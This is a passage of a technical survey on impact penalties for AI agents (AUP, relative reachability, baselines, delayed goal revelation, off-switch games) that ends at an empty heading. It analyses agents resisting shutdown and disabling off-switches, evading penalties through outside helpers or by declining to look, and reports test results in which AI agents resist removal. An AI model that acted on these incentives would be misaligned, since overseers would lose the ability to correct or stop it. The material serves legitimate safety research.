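Reachability measures can register some later harms even without a rollout. If an agent drops a vase that nobody can catch, every state with the vase whole and back on its shelf becomes unreachable as soon as the agent lets go, and an agent that can work this out is penalized immediately. The one-step comparison fails worst when the agent could still prevent the harm but will not. An agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt can lift it off again at the next step, so it has lost almost none of its options and receives almost no penalty.

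In a similar example from Turner and colleagues, an agent will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With their discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch at the first step gives this goal a value of 250. Waiting one step gives it a value of 249, because the best policy for staying on would disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is the difference, only 1. If the penalty instead uses an inaction rollout, the agent does nothing at every step, shuts down and gets 0 from then on, so disabling the switch incurs a penalty of about 250.

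One-step comparisons are still used where a system only has to flag an action. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on pricing the actions of software agents, compares the state of outside systems, such as ledgers and databases, right after an action with the state they would be in had the agent done nothing. The action has a side effect if the two states differ and the agent cannot freely and instantly reverse the change. This test catches a payment or an email as soon as the agent sends it, but estimating the later damage requires a forecast.

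### How far ahead should the rollout look?

Turner and colleagues' planning agents compared the two futures at a single moment, time step 9. This is simple to compute, but the agent pays nothing for a harm that comes later. Krakovna and colleagues compare the futures at every step k and give each comparison a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ. The weights add up to 1. If an option is worth 1 until the vase breaks and 0 afterwards, and the vase breaks k steps after the action, the penalty for losing it is

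(1 − γ) × (γᵏ + γᵏ⁺¹ + …) = γᵏ

| The vase breaks after | Comparison 9 steps ahead only | All steps, γ = 0.97 | All steps, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 1 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 8 steps | 1 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| 12 steps | 0 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| 60 steps | 0 | 0.16 | 0.55 |

With a rollout, the agent receives the penalty when it acts, so credit assignment is no longer a problem. But at γ = 0.97, a harm 60 steps away still counts for only 0.16 of its full weight, the same as an ordinary penalty that arrives 60 steps late. The designer can reduce this discounting by giving the rollout a slower discount than the reward.

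Looking further ahead requires a better model and gives small differences more time to grow. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) point out that lifting a finger can change the weather, and thereby which children are born, so a sufficiently detailed forecast makes nearly every action appear to have an enormous effect. They conclude that a useful measure should count only effects that the agent can predict to some extent.

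Long rollouts can also hide harm, because the longer the agent imagines itself doing nothing, the more likely it is that some other disaster will mask the effect of its action. Krakovna and colleagues mention an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. If the agent spills coffee in the car, the rollouts with and without the spill end in the same wreck. If the crash comes five steps into each rollout, a comparison nine steps ahead shows no difference. A comparison over all steps at γ = 0.99 gives the spill 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%, of the weight it would have without the crash.

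A penalty can also register a harm that would never happen. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that can jump but cannot plan its landing, because the rollout assumes it does nothing after take-off. The penalty therefore includes a fall that the agent would have avoided. They suggest having the agent follow its current policy in the rollout instead of doing nothing.

Another option is to replace doing nothing with a safer reference, such as following the road, although Krakovna and colleagues say that this is hard to define independently of a particular task. Outside toy worlds, even "doing nothing" has no clear meaning. Marklund and colleagues cite a proposal by Kosoy for agents that can hand control to a human at any step. It judges an agent's performance against the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to the human. A penalty could use the same reference wherever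 a person is available to take over.

### Paying for a harm that the agent could still prevent

Perfectly forecasting what would happen if the agent did nothing still does not fully solve the problem. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) describes an agent that has to drive along a straight road. Once the agent has accelerated, the car keeps moving unless the agent brakes. The car is heading towards a red light and a pedestrian who is crossing the road.

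With the stepwise baseline and inaction rollouts, the agent receives the penalty for the pedestrian's death when it accelerates, because the car would hit the pedestrian if the agent did nothing more. It receives this penalty even if it later brakes. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so the agent receives no further penalty for driving on.

Suppose the trip is worth 10, or 9.8 if the agent waits at the light, and the penalty for the pedestrian's death is 6 after multiplying by λ. This example ignores all other effects of driving. If the measure counts only losses, as relative reachability does, braking adds no penalty. If it counts every change, as AUP does, braking adds another penalty of 6, because saving the pedestrian departs from the default. For the initial-inaction baseline, the table compares the end of the trip with a world in which the car never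 left.

| Plan | Stepwise, losses only | Stepwise, all changes | Initial inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the light | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Brake and wait | 9.8 − 6 = 3.8 | 9.8 − 12 = −2.2 | 9.8 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With either stepwise penalty, the agent runs the light, and raising λ does not help. If the penalty for the death is below 10, the agent kills the pedestrian, and if it is above 10, the agent never sets off. No value of λ produces the desired behaviour, which is to drive to the light, wait and drive on. Lindner and colleagues warn that designers who start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful may jump straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour, as they would here.

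Using the agent's own policy in the rollout would help only partly. An agent that planned to brake would no longer be penalized for accelerating. But once the car was moving, the agent could save time by running the light instead, and it would still incur no penalty for going ahead. To prevent this, the penalty would have to apply to the plan for the whole trip.

### When should an agent undo what it has done?

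Braking at the light is a form of offsetting because it cancels the earlier acceleration. The stepwise baseline therefore removes the agent's incentive to brake, just as it removes the incentive to put the rescued vase back on the belt.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an agent must open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and then has no reason to close the door. With the initial-inaction baseline, the agent compares the outcome with a world in which it stayed at home and the vase is intact, so it closes the door behind it.

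Whether the agent should undo its action depends on the purpose of the task. The agent opens the door only to leave, and the draught serves no purpose, so the agent should close the door afterwards. In the conveyor belt example, the task is to save the vase, so the agent should not put the vase back on the belt. A baseline contains no information about the task's purpose, so the stepwise baseline discourages undoing in both cases, while the initial-inaction baseline encourages it in both.

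Researchers have not agreed on how to resolve this trade-off. The stepwise baseline was the usual choice in 2020, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses it because it penalizes the agent only once for each action and never for inaction. Krakovna and colleagues recommended returning to the initial inaction baseline so that the penalty would cover delayed harm, and they built a new kind of reward on it.

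### A reward for future tasks

Their future-task reward starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. If the agent has broken the vase, it can no longer put flowers in it. At each step the agent therefore receives, besides its task reward,

β × D × Σ F(i) γ^Nᵢ(s), summed over possible future tasks i

Each future task i is to reach some goal state. F(i) is the probability of task i, with all goal states equally likely, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps on the best route from s to the goal. D is 1 when the current task has ended and 1 − γ before that. β sets the weight given to future tasks, and Krakovna and colleagues use the highest value at which the agent still completes its current task.

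In this form, the reward gives the agent a reason to save the sushi from the customer, because some future tasks involve sushi. To remove this incentive, the method adds an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing since the start. Both agents then head for the goal of the future task, and the real agent gets its reward only when both have arrived. This replaces Nᵢ(s) with the larger of the two agents' distances to the goal.

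Suppose γ is 0.9, the real agent is two steps from a goal, and the reference agent is five steps away. The reward for that task is 0.9⁵ = 0.59, so the real agent gains nothing from being closer than the reference agent. If the real agent is instead five steps away and the reference agent two, the reward is again 0.59, but doing nothing would have earned 0.9² = 0.81, so the real agent has lost 0.22. When the customer has eaten the sushi in the reference world, every task that needs the sushi gives zero reward whatever the real agent does.

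The future-task reward uses the larger of the agent's distance and the reference agent's distance, so it is never higher than an agent would get by doing nothing. Without a task to perform, the agent therefore has no reason to interfere. In a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one result, the shortfall on each task equals the loss that relative reachability counts. The main change from the earlier penalty is the baseline, and this change makes the agent close the door.

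The proof does not cover environments with random events. The appendix to *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* gives the example of a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere when the person knocks it over, and should not break the vase in the other 90% of cases. It must therefore compare its effects with what would have happened without it on that occasion, rather than with an average over all occasions. A simulator can replay the same random events with and without the agent, but it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

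### Repairs for unwanted offsetting

If the penalty again compares outcomes with inaction from the start, the agent again has a reason to put the vase back on the belt. Vika proposes to prevent this offsetting through the task reward. Suppose the agent earns 10 once for lifting the vase off the belt, then receives a penalty of 1 for each step the vase stays intact, because it would have broken by default. With 18 steps left, the penalty for keeping the vase intact would total 18, so the agent puts it back. If the agent instead earns 2 for every step the vase is intact, it gains 1 per step after the penalty and leaves the vase off the belt. The argument for this fix is that a reward function already has to describe what the agent should achieve, even if it cannot list everything the agent should avoid.

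Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make other side effects worthwhile. Many tasks have no finished state to reward, because the agent earns its reward gradually. And an agent that continues to earn reward after finishing its task has a new reason to resist being switched off.

Where such a reward is impractical, Vika suggests restarting the baseline whenever the agent receives its task reward. The agent then compares the world with what would have happened had it done nothing since that reward. The rescued vase becomes part of the baseline, while the agent still has a reason to close the door on its way to the store. This works only if rewards mark real completion of the task. If the designer also gives small rewards for progress, as is common in training, each one restarts the baseline, and the agent may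 not be penalized for the later effects of its earlier actions. The agent also needs inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end, or it will miss harms that have not yet occurred.

The initial-inaction baseline depends on how many steps have passed since the start, whereas standard learning methods assume that the reward depends only on the current state. Sampling offers two ways around this. The agent can compare its state with one drawn at random from a single inaction rollout, or it can receive one penalty at the start, based on where its policy and inaction would each lead after a random number of steps, N. The second method makes braking worthwhile in the red-light case, because the comparison includes the agent's plan to brake. But it requires a complete model of the environment, while the first requires only a model of what happens when the agent does nothing. If N is too small,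 the agent again misses the harm.

Naiff and Goel consider a compromise between the two inaction baselines, in which the agent compares a plan of a fixed number of steps with doing nothing over the same period. The agent has a reason to undo its effects within that period, but can still miss harm that appears later. They see some merit in limiting the undoing to this period. Closing a door a minute after opening it is nearly always right, and even unwanted offsetting may do little damage so soon, but reversing a change from years ago could do severe harm because people may have come to rely on it.

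None of these repairs can distinguish the door case from the rescued vase case without using the task reward. Lindner and colleagues propose making the distinction with a causal graph, which shows which events cause which others. The agent would not undo the effects of reaching its goal, but could undo anything else. Somebody has to supply the graph, and it is an open question how to extend the idea to tasks without a distinct goal state.

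### Paying to limit one's own future choices

An agent's preferences are inconsistent over time if it would give up reward now to restrict what it can do later. Side-effect penalties can cause this inconsistency. Suppose a robot's only auxiliary goal is to press a red button, and the value of that goal is 0.9 raised to the number of steps until the robot can press it. The robot does not plan to press the button, but its route to work passes nearby. It starts six steps from the button, comes within two and ends six steps away again. The value of the auxiliary goal rises from 0.53 to 0.81 and falls back to 0.53. A stepwise AUP penalty counts the change in both directions, for a total of 0.56.

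Now suppose the robot can first disable its own arm for 20 steps. It then can't press the button for at least 20 steps, wherever it walks in the meantime, so the goal is worth about 0.12. The robot is penalized 0.41 for this drop and nothing for the walk. The total is less than the penalty for walking past the button with a working arm, so the robot scores better by disabling its arm, even though it was never going to press the button.

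In *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Stuart Armstrong (2020) concludes that the inconsistency comes from the penalty's dependence on the agent's available actions, not from the stepwise baseline, which starts afresh at every step. AUP and relative reachability both depend on what the agent could achieve if it used those actions as well as possible, so removing an action changes the penalty. This happens with the other baselines too. If a penalty depended only on the current and previous states of the world, it would be an ordinary reward function, and the agent would have no reason to restrict its own actions.

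Armstrong adds that this consistency may depend only on how the situation is described. A designer could record "the arm does not work" as a fact about the world instead of a change in the actions available to the agent. The agent would then be formally consistent but might still disable its arm. One reader of the post suggests calculating the penalty outside the agent, as though all the agent's actions were still available. Disabling the arm would then not reduce the penalty, but the calculation would have to account for every way an agent can restrict itself.

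The same incentive could sometimes do good. If the driving agent could switch on an automatic brake before setting off, the car would stop at the red light even if the agent did nothing, so the penalty for accelerating would no longer include the pedestrian's death.

An agent may also avoid the penalty by having another agent act for it. Naiff and Goel review an argument that AUP and relative reachability measure what the agent itself can do, but not what a machine it has built can do. Building a helper does not avoid a penalty on lost options, because the agent still loses them. It can avoid a penalty on gaining power, as long as the helper is outside the agent's control when it begins to act. The agent's own abilities then stay the same while the helper's grow, and whatever the helper does later is part of the default.

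## Is keeping options open the right response to a goal revealed later?

AUP and relative reachability penalize an agent for losing options because people may later want the agent to use one of them. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) turns this reasoning into a game with an exact solution, so we can check when keeping options open is the best policy.

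The game has two players, a human and an assistant. Both see the full state of the world, but only the human knows the true reward function. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible reward function. At a random step, the human fully reveals the true one, and from then on the assistant acts optimally for that function. The assistant can't affect when the reveal happens, and it learns nothing more about its goal until then.

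Turner and colleagues compare the assistant to an Uber driver without a passenger, who benefits from waiting near many likely customers. A restaurant is in the same position before its first order.

### What the best policy trades off

Before the reveal, the assistant cannot tell which of the possible goals is the true one. The reward it expects in a state s is therefore the average of what the goals would pay there, written R̄(s). After the reveal, it pursues the true goal from whatever state it has reached. Let V̄(s) be the best return the assistant could get from s onward if it knew its goal, averaged over the possible goals. If the reveal comes at step t, the expected return is

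R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗ⁻¹R̄(sₜ₋₁) + γᵗV̄(sₜ)

and the best policy maximises the average of this sum over the possible values of t. All the terms except the last favour states that pay well on average. The last term favours states from which the assistant could do well at whichever goal turns out to be the true one. If every state pays the same on average, only this ability matters. If the reveal is extremely far off, discounting makes the last term negligible, and the assistant should simply maximise average reward.

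The solution is simplest when the human has the same chance p of revealing the goal at every step. The time already spent waiting then says nothing about how much longer the wait will be, so the assistant needs only one rule for each state. Whenever it enters a state, it learns its goal with probability p and can expect V̄(s) from there on. Otherwise it collects R̄(s) on average and carries on without knowing. Turner and colleagues prove that the best policy before the reveal is the optimal policy of an ordinary MDP with the reward

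R′(s) = (1 − p) R̄(s) + p V̄(s)

and the discount factor (1 − p)γ, which is below γ because the period of ignorance may end at any step. Standard methods can therefore solve the game efficiently, although the goal is hidden. The average wait is 1/p steps, so a designer who expects to correct the agent after about 20 steps would set p to 0.05.

### When waiting pays

In an invented example with γ = 0.9, the agent starts in state B, where it can stay or move to state A. Once in A, it can never leave. With probability 0.7, the true goal gives a reward of 1 per step in A and 0 in B. Otherwise, the rewards are swapped.

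The average rewards are R̄(A) = 0.7 and R̄(B) = 0.3. A reward of 1 at every step is worth 10, so V̄(A) = 0.7 × 10 = 7. An agent that learns its goal in B either moves to A, which is worth 9 because the reward starts one step later, or stays for 10. This gives V̄(B) = 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 10 = 9.3. The formula then gives

R′(A) = 0.7(1 − p) + 7p = 0.7 + 6.3p

R′(B) = 0.3(1 − p) + 9.3p = 0.3 + 9p

Waiting in B is best when R′(B) is the larger of the two, which requires p to be above 0.4 ÷ 2.7, or about 0.15.

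| Chance of a reveal at each step | Average wait | Expected return from waiting in B | Expected return from moving to A at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 steps | 4.96 | 6.60 |
| 0.1 | 10 steps | 5.98 | 6.60 |
| 0.2 | 5 steps | 7.05 | 6.60 |
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 8.15 | 6.60 |

Each step of waiting without a reveal loses 0.4 in average reward, and being in B when the reveal comes gains 2.3. At p = 0.1, the gain comes too rarely to offset the loss, so the best policy takes an irreversible step with a 30% chance of being permanently wrong. More patient agents should wait longer. With γ = 0.99, waiting is best whenever p is above about 0.013, a threshold at which the average wait is 74 steps.

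### How the solution differs from AUP

Turner and colleagues also write the solution as a penalized reward:

R̄(s) − [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [V̄(baseline state) − V̄(s)]

where the baseline is initial inaction. The average reward R̄ takes the place of the task reward, and the penalty weight is the odds of a reveal at each step. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, concludes from this that AUP becomes more conservative when the designer expects to correct the agent later. The formula implies the opposite, since the weight is 1 at p = 0.5 and only about 0.05 at p = 0.05. An agent that will probably wait a long time for its true goal has less reason to keep itself ready for it.

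The game only partly resembles AUP. AUP penalizes any change in what the agent could achieve, while the game rewards gains in ability as much as it penalizes losses. Changing or removing the baseline also has no effect on the best policy in the game. The agent cannot change what would have happened if it had done nothing, so the formula subtracts the same amount whatever the agent does. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they have not derived AUP, or any other existing method, as a solution to the game.

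Without a working baseline, the agent has a reason to interfere with other people. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* demonstrates this in a world that moves permanently from one state to another unless the agent prevents it. Each possible future task is to reach one of the two states. If the agent cares only about future tasks, it stops the change whenever

F(first state) > (1 − γ) × F(second state)

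where F is the probability of each task. At γ = 0.9, a chance of more than 1 in 11 that someone will want the first state is enough. This is the incentive to take the sushi away from the customer, which the future-task reward removes with its reference agent. A subtracted constant cannot do that.

### Does AUP do well by the game's standard?

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in two small gridworlds. In Options, the agent's fastest way to reach its goal cell is to push a crate into a corner, where the crate stays stuck. In Damage, the side effect is bumping into a pacing person. A plain agent maximised the reward for being on the goal cell, while an AUP agent also received a penalty based on 20 random auxiliary goals.

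The correction came at step 10. An agent's score was its return under the true goal up to then, plus the best return still possible from the state it had reached. Neither agent knew the true goals in advance. Turner and colleagues used 1,000 goals that each gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. They also used a designed goal, which gave a reward of 1 for being on the goal cell and −2 for the side effect, and its inverse, which rewarded the side effect.

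| AUP agent's score minus plain agent's score | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Share of random goals with a positive difference | 78% | 49% |
| Mean difference on random goals | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Median difference on random goals | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Difference on the designed goal | 472 | 495 |
| Difference on its inverse | −2 | −20 |

With a discount factor of 0.996, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 250. On that scale, the average advantage on random goals is modest in Options and negligible in Damage. Turner and colleagues do not know why the two worlds differ. The random goals came from the same distribution as AUP's auxiliary goals, so the test favoured AUP. The large advantages on the designed goal are unsurprising, because Turner and colleagues designed AUP to pass these cases.

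The results on the inverse goal are more informative. An agent can never get the crate out of the corner once it has pushed it in, but an agent that has kept it out of the corner can still push it in after the correction, so it loses only a little reward if somebody wanted the crate there.

In an additional experiment, Turner and colleagues removed the absolute value from AUP's penalty, so that the agent was penalized for gaining ability and rewarded for losing it. The agent behaved exactly as before. This casts doubt on the idea that AUP spares the crate because it penalizes lost options. The comparison also left out an agent that solved the game exactly, so it cannot show how close AUP comes to the best possible score.

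### Who supplies the possible goals?

The theorems take the probabilities of the possible goals as given, and the best policy can depend heavily on them. If the goal rewarded in A has a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.7, waiting in B is best only when p is above 0.89. A designer who wrongly believes the probability is 0.9 and sets p to 0.5 gets an agent that moves to A at once. Its expected return is 6.60, compared with 8.15 for waiting.

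Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, show that the same evidence can support opposite policies. Their agent works in a kitchen where it can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or avocado toast. None of these steps is reversible. One source strongly favours cake and the other strongly favours toast, while both mildly favour pasta. If one source is right, the agent should make dough, which both cake and toast require. But if each source could be wrong about each dish separately, the person may want only pasta, and the agent should leave the flour unused. They tested seven ways of combining the sources, and the agent's behaviour depended on whether the method allowed for such separate errors.

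Penalising harm to a broad set of goals protects more options, but it can leave the agent with nothing useful to do. Krasheninnikov and colleagues reduce this problem by changing when the penalty applies. An ordinary AUP agent includes future penalties in its planning, so it may reject a whole plan because of its final step. Their agent plans without the penalty and subtracts it only when choosing its next action. It can therefore start the plan, pause before the step that would destroy an option, and ask what the person wants. When one source favoured only cake and the other only toast, the agent was supposed to make dough and stop, but the methods that best balanced the two goals sometimes did nothing.

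### Guarding options against the people who may correct the agent

Turner and colleagues warn that an agent which maximises its ability to pursue goals may prevent people from correcting it, or go so far away that they cannot easily reach it. Neither can happen in the game, because the agent is told its goal whatever it does. Under that assumption, the agent has no reason to avoid being told, since knowing its goal can only raise its return.

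A shutdown is different. Suppose the agent in B could be switched off before the reveal, and that being off gives a reward of 0 under every possible goal. At p = 0.5, staying on and waiting has a value of 8.15, so the agent would disable its off-switch if it could. Seeing an operator walk towards the switch would not change this choice, because the game assumes that nothing before the reveal gives information about the goal. AUP, by contrast, penalizes the agent for escaping a shutdown. The 2022 experiment did not test this difference, because it left out the off-switch world from the 2019 paper by Turner and colleagues.

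*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how uncertainty about the goal can make an agent accept being shut down. Suppose an action is worth 10 with probability 0.7 and −10 otherwise, being switched off is worth 0, and a human knows whether the action is good. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. Waiting, and letting the human switch the agent off if the action is bad, is worth 7. The agent leaves the switch alone because the human can use knowledge that the agent lacks.

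Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also find that an agent that treats its reward as certain has an incentive to disable its off switch unless the human is perfectly rational. The assistant in the delayed specification game becomes such an agent as soon as it hears its goal. If the human described the goal wrongly, the assistant has no reason to accept a later correction. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows the human's preferences to change every round, but only in a sequence fixed before the game begins. It also proves fundamental limits on learning the best assistance when preferences can adapt during play.

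Even uncertainty may not be enough when the agent knows something the human does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the human knows which operating system version is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a utility of 0.

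| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human does best by approving only on version 2.0, which earns 1 on average. Under the best pair of policies, which earns 1.75, the assistant runs the code for version 1.0 without asking, because that code can do little damage, and asks only about the code for version 2.0. It therefore bypasses the human half the time, although the human is rational and both want the same thing. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information never lowers the best expected payoff, but it can make the assistant ask less often.

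*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) suggests that the problem goes well beyond these games. It proves that, in a range of MDPs, most reward functions have optimal policies that keep options open and avoid shutdown. The paper cautions that most real tasks are partly observed and that learned policies are rarely optimal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent may find power useful without pursuing it by any means. Money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. His objection is a good reason not to treat the theorems as forecasts about all AI systems, but it does not help the assistant in the delayed specification game unless the designer includes such values in the possible goals.

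AI agents already resist removal in tests, for several reasons. *SurvAIval* (2026) examined agents that use tools over many turns. In episodes with self-preserving behaviour, the agents cited their own fate 37% of the time, their task 30% and other people 19%. As a share of all episodes, self-preserving cases in which agents cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3% when the stakes were lowered, but those in which they cited the task stayed at 12%. The task-related cases are closest to the incentive in the game, where staying on helps the agent only to achieve a goal.

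One possible remedy is to rank accepting correction above preserving options. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* argues that no single reward can guarantee this in every partly observed environment where the agent can tamper with its reward and some disasters are mistakenly rewarded. The paper's design gives the highest weight to waiting for human approval, followed by keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, the AUP term and finally the task. In a single round, if the weights are far enough apart, the agent always waits for approval, however large the task reward.

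The paper extends the guarantee to many rounds, but only for agents that give little weight to the future. The safety margin for the AUP term must exceed 2γ ÷ (1 − γ) times the largest possible total of all five terms, where γ is the discount factor. That margin can be no larger than the AUP term's own weight, which is less than a quarter of the total, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. A harm two steps away then counts for at most about 1% of its full size.

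## What happens when the agent cannot see its own side effects?

AUP, relative reachability and the future-task reward all compare the agent's current state with a baseline state. In the examples so far, the agent could see its state and calculate the baseline from a correct model. An agent that has only a belief about its state must estimate every part of the comparison.

| Part of the penalty | What the agent must know | What can go wrong |
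|---|---|---|
| Current state | what it has changed | damage it cannot see looks like no damage |
| Baseline state | what the world would be like without its action | nobody ever observes this state, so nothing corrects the estimate directly |
| Inaction rollout | how both states would develop | errors build up with every predicted step |
| Value of other goals | what it could still achieve from each state | losing an object it does not know about costs it no options |

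Errors in a rollout build up quickly. A model that predicts each step correctly 98% of the time gets a whole 60-step rollout right only about 30% of the time.

### A vase behind a curtain

Suppose a robot has to put a crate in each of many rooms. It can shove the crate against a curtain, or put it somewhere else and lose 1 unit of reward. In one room in ten, a vase stands behind the curtain and the shove breaks it. The robot's camera shows the same curtain whether it hides an intact vase, a broken one or none. The penalty for a broken vase is 5 after multiplying by λ.

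| The robot computes the penalty from | Penalty if there is a vase | Penalty if there is none | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| the true state | 5 | 0 | shoves only where there is no vase |
| the camera image | 0 | 0 | always shoves |
| the most likely state | 0 | 0 | always shoves |
| its belief | 0.5 | 0.5 | always shoves |

The last row averages the penalty over the robot's belief, as *Learning What Information to Give in Partially Observed Domains* (2018) does with rewards. This works if the belief is right, because shoving then does 0.5 of damage per room on average, which is less than the reward lost by putting the crate elsewhere. But the robot never sees a broken vase, so it can't find out whether its belief is right. If vases actually stand in four rooms out of ten, the average damage is 2 and the robot should stop shoving, but it carries on.

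Now suppose the robot can look behind the curtain without losing any points. With the penalty averaged over its belief, looking raises its expected score by 0.4, because it loses 1 point in one room out of ten instead of an expected 0.5 points for damage in every room. With the penalty based on the most likely state, looking lowers its expected score by 0.1, so the robot has a reason not to look. If it looked, it would sometimes find a vase and have to put the crate elsewhere, whereas a robot that doesn't look records no penalty at all.

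Naiff and Goel describe a more general form of this incentive. The agent uses its own world model to compute both the baseline and how far it has deviated from that baseline, so it can lower the penalty by changing the model instead of its behaviour. They think this incentive is stronger than the one to tamper with a reward signal, because an agent whose model understates its side effects is also freer to pursue its goals in the real world. They offer no experiments, and the argument applies only to agents that can alter their own models.

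Averaging can also remove a penalty completely. For example, a lever that works only at this moment might open a gate if it is closed and close it if it is open. The gate is behind a wall and is equally likely to be open or closed. Pulling the lever always changes the gate, but the probability that it is open is 0.5 whether or not the agent pulls. If an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 when the gate is open, its expected value is 0.5 in both cases, so AUP gives a penalty of 0. The agent would get the correct penalty of 1 by comparing pulling with not pulling for each possible starting position, then averaging the sizes of the differences.

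Comparing randomly sampled futures has the opposite fault, because it can penalize harmless actions. Two independent samples of a coin toss differ half the time, even if the agent never touched the coin. In a simulator, the agent can avoid both errors by replaying the same random events in both futures.

### Do the main methods need to see everything?

Schimpf and Fluri's *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, which contains no experiments, objects that relative reachability, AUP and the future-task reward all assume full observability. It also argues that uncertainty accumulates too fast for anyone to compute the rollouts properly. This affects the future-task reward most, because that method has to simulate inaction from the start. The paper concedes that AUP should work wherever an agent can learn a value function, since learning one does not require seeing the whole state.

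The objection is right about the methods as researchers have defined them, but their formulas can be rewritten in terms of beliefs, because a belief can serve as the state of an ordinary MDP. Relative reachability is the hardest to convert, since there are infinitely many beliefs to average over. The concession about AUP is less reassuring than it sounds, because the robot with the curtain could learn a value function from its camera images and the resulting penalty would still be zero.

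Better sensors would not solve every case. In a comment on Vika's post about baselines, Turner notes that some effects are too distant to change the agent's own options. If the agent causes vases to break on the other side of the planet, the values of its auxiliary goals stay the same and AUP gives no penalty. Turner thinks a penalty covering such effects would need information about what they mean to people. He mainly wants AUP to stop agents from seeking power, which does not require penalizing these distant effects.

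One alternative is to measure the world instead of the agent's options. Naiff and Goel discuss a proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein to track billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. This could reveal distant damage if the designers chose the right features. But the agent would have to estimate most of them, so it could still miss damage.

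### Learning the penalty from people

If the agent cannot work out the penalty, people may be able to supply it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) studies agents that start with no knowledge of their side effects. The agent collects feedback on its actions, trains a model to predict the penalty in other situations and then plans again.

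One method replaces the penalty weight λ with a slack, which is the largest loss of expected task reward that the user will accept. Within that limit, the agent minimizes the penalty. To find the smallest slack that lets the agent avoid harmful actions, the method solves the task with all actions allowed, solves it again without the harmful ones, and takes the difference in expected reward. If the short path past a vase is worth 10 and the detour 9, the slack is 1. In test problems where the agent could avoid all side effects, the slack was typically within 15% of the expected cost of the task.

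Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method on 15 × 15 grids. In one task, a robot pushed a box across a floor where some surfaces were easy to spoil. In the other, a car could splash pedestrians by driving fast through puddles. Severe side effects had a penalty of 10 and mild ones 5. The results depended on the kind of feedback:

- Corrections, in which a person stops the agent and names a better action, required few samples but constant supervision.
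- Exact penalties for randomly chosen actions reduced the damage considerably after 500 queries, as did simple approval or disapproval of such actions.
- Demonstrations did not always reduce the damage much, because they contain no information about places the demonstrator never visits.

All of this requires the agent to see whatever makes an action harmful. When Saisubramanian and colleagues left the floor surface out of the robot's state, the robot knew only whether it was pushing the box. People disapproved of pushing in some places and approved of it in others, but the robot could not tell these places apart. At best, such a robot learns an average penalty that is the same for every push, so the shortest route still looks best even if it crosses a rug.

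*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) makes questions more efficient by letting the robot choose both where to ask for feedback and which kind to request. The robot learned to reduce side effects in four simulated environments. But it still predicts harm from features of the state, so better questions cannot make up for a missing feature. The 2022 method also assumes that each side effect appears immediately after the action and is not catastrophic, and it cannot penalize a sequence of actions that does harm only as a whole.

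### Changing the room instead of the agent

Saisubramanian and colleagues also propose environment shaping, which changes the agent's surroundings and leaves the agent unaware of its side effects. The agent plans its task and shows a person some sample routes. The person estimates the damage and picks the change whose reduction in damage, minus the cost of making it, is largest. The agent then plans again, and this repeats until the damage is acceptable or no worthwhile change remains. For instance, covering a rug with a protective sheet prevents damage to it even if the robot has no information about rugs.

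In a box-pushing test with 24 possible changes, the person needed to see at most five routes to find a change that prevented all the damage and left the robot's plan unchanged. In a driving test with potholes, the car could accept up to 25% more travel cost. Considering every possible change eliminated the damage after ten observed routes, while considering four changes only reduced it. Learning from feedback failed in both tests because the agents' states did not include the relevant features.

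Environment shaping makes a person, instead of the agent, responsible for dealing with hidden state. That person must know what could break, predict the agent's routes and control the surroundings. A change that suits one task may also get in the way of another task or another agent. Shaping the environment is realistic for a warehouse, but much less so for a software agent that works on systems belonging to many people.

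### Counting the loss to other agents

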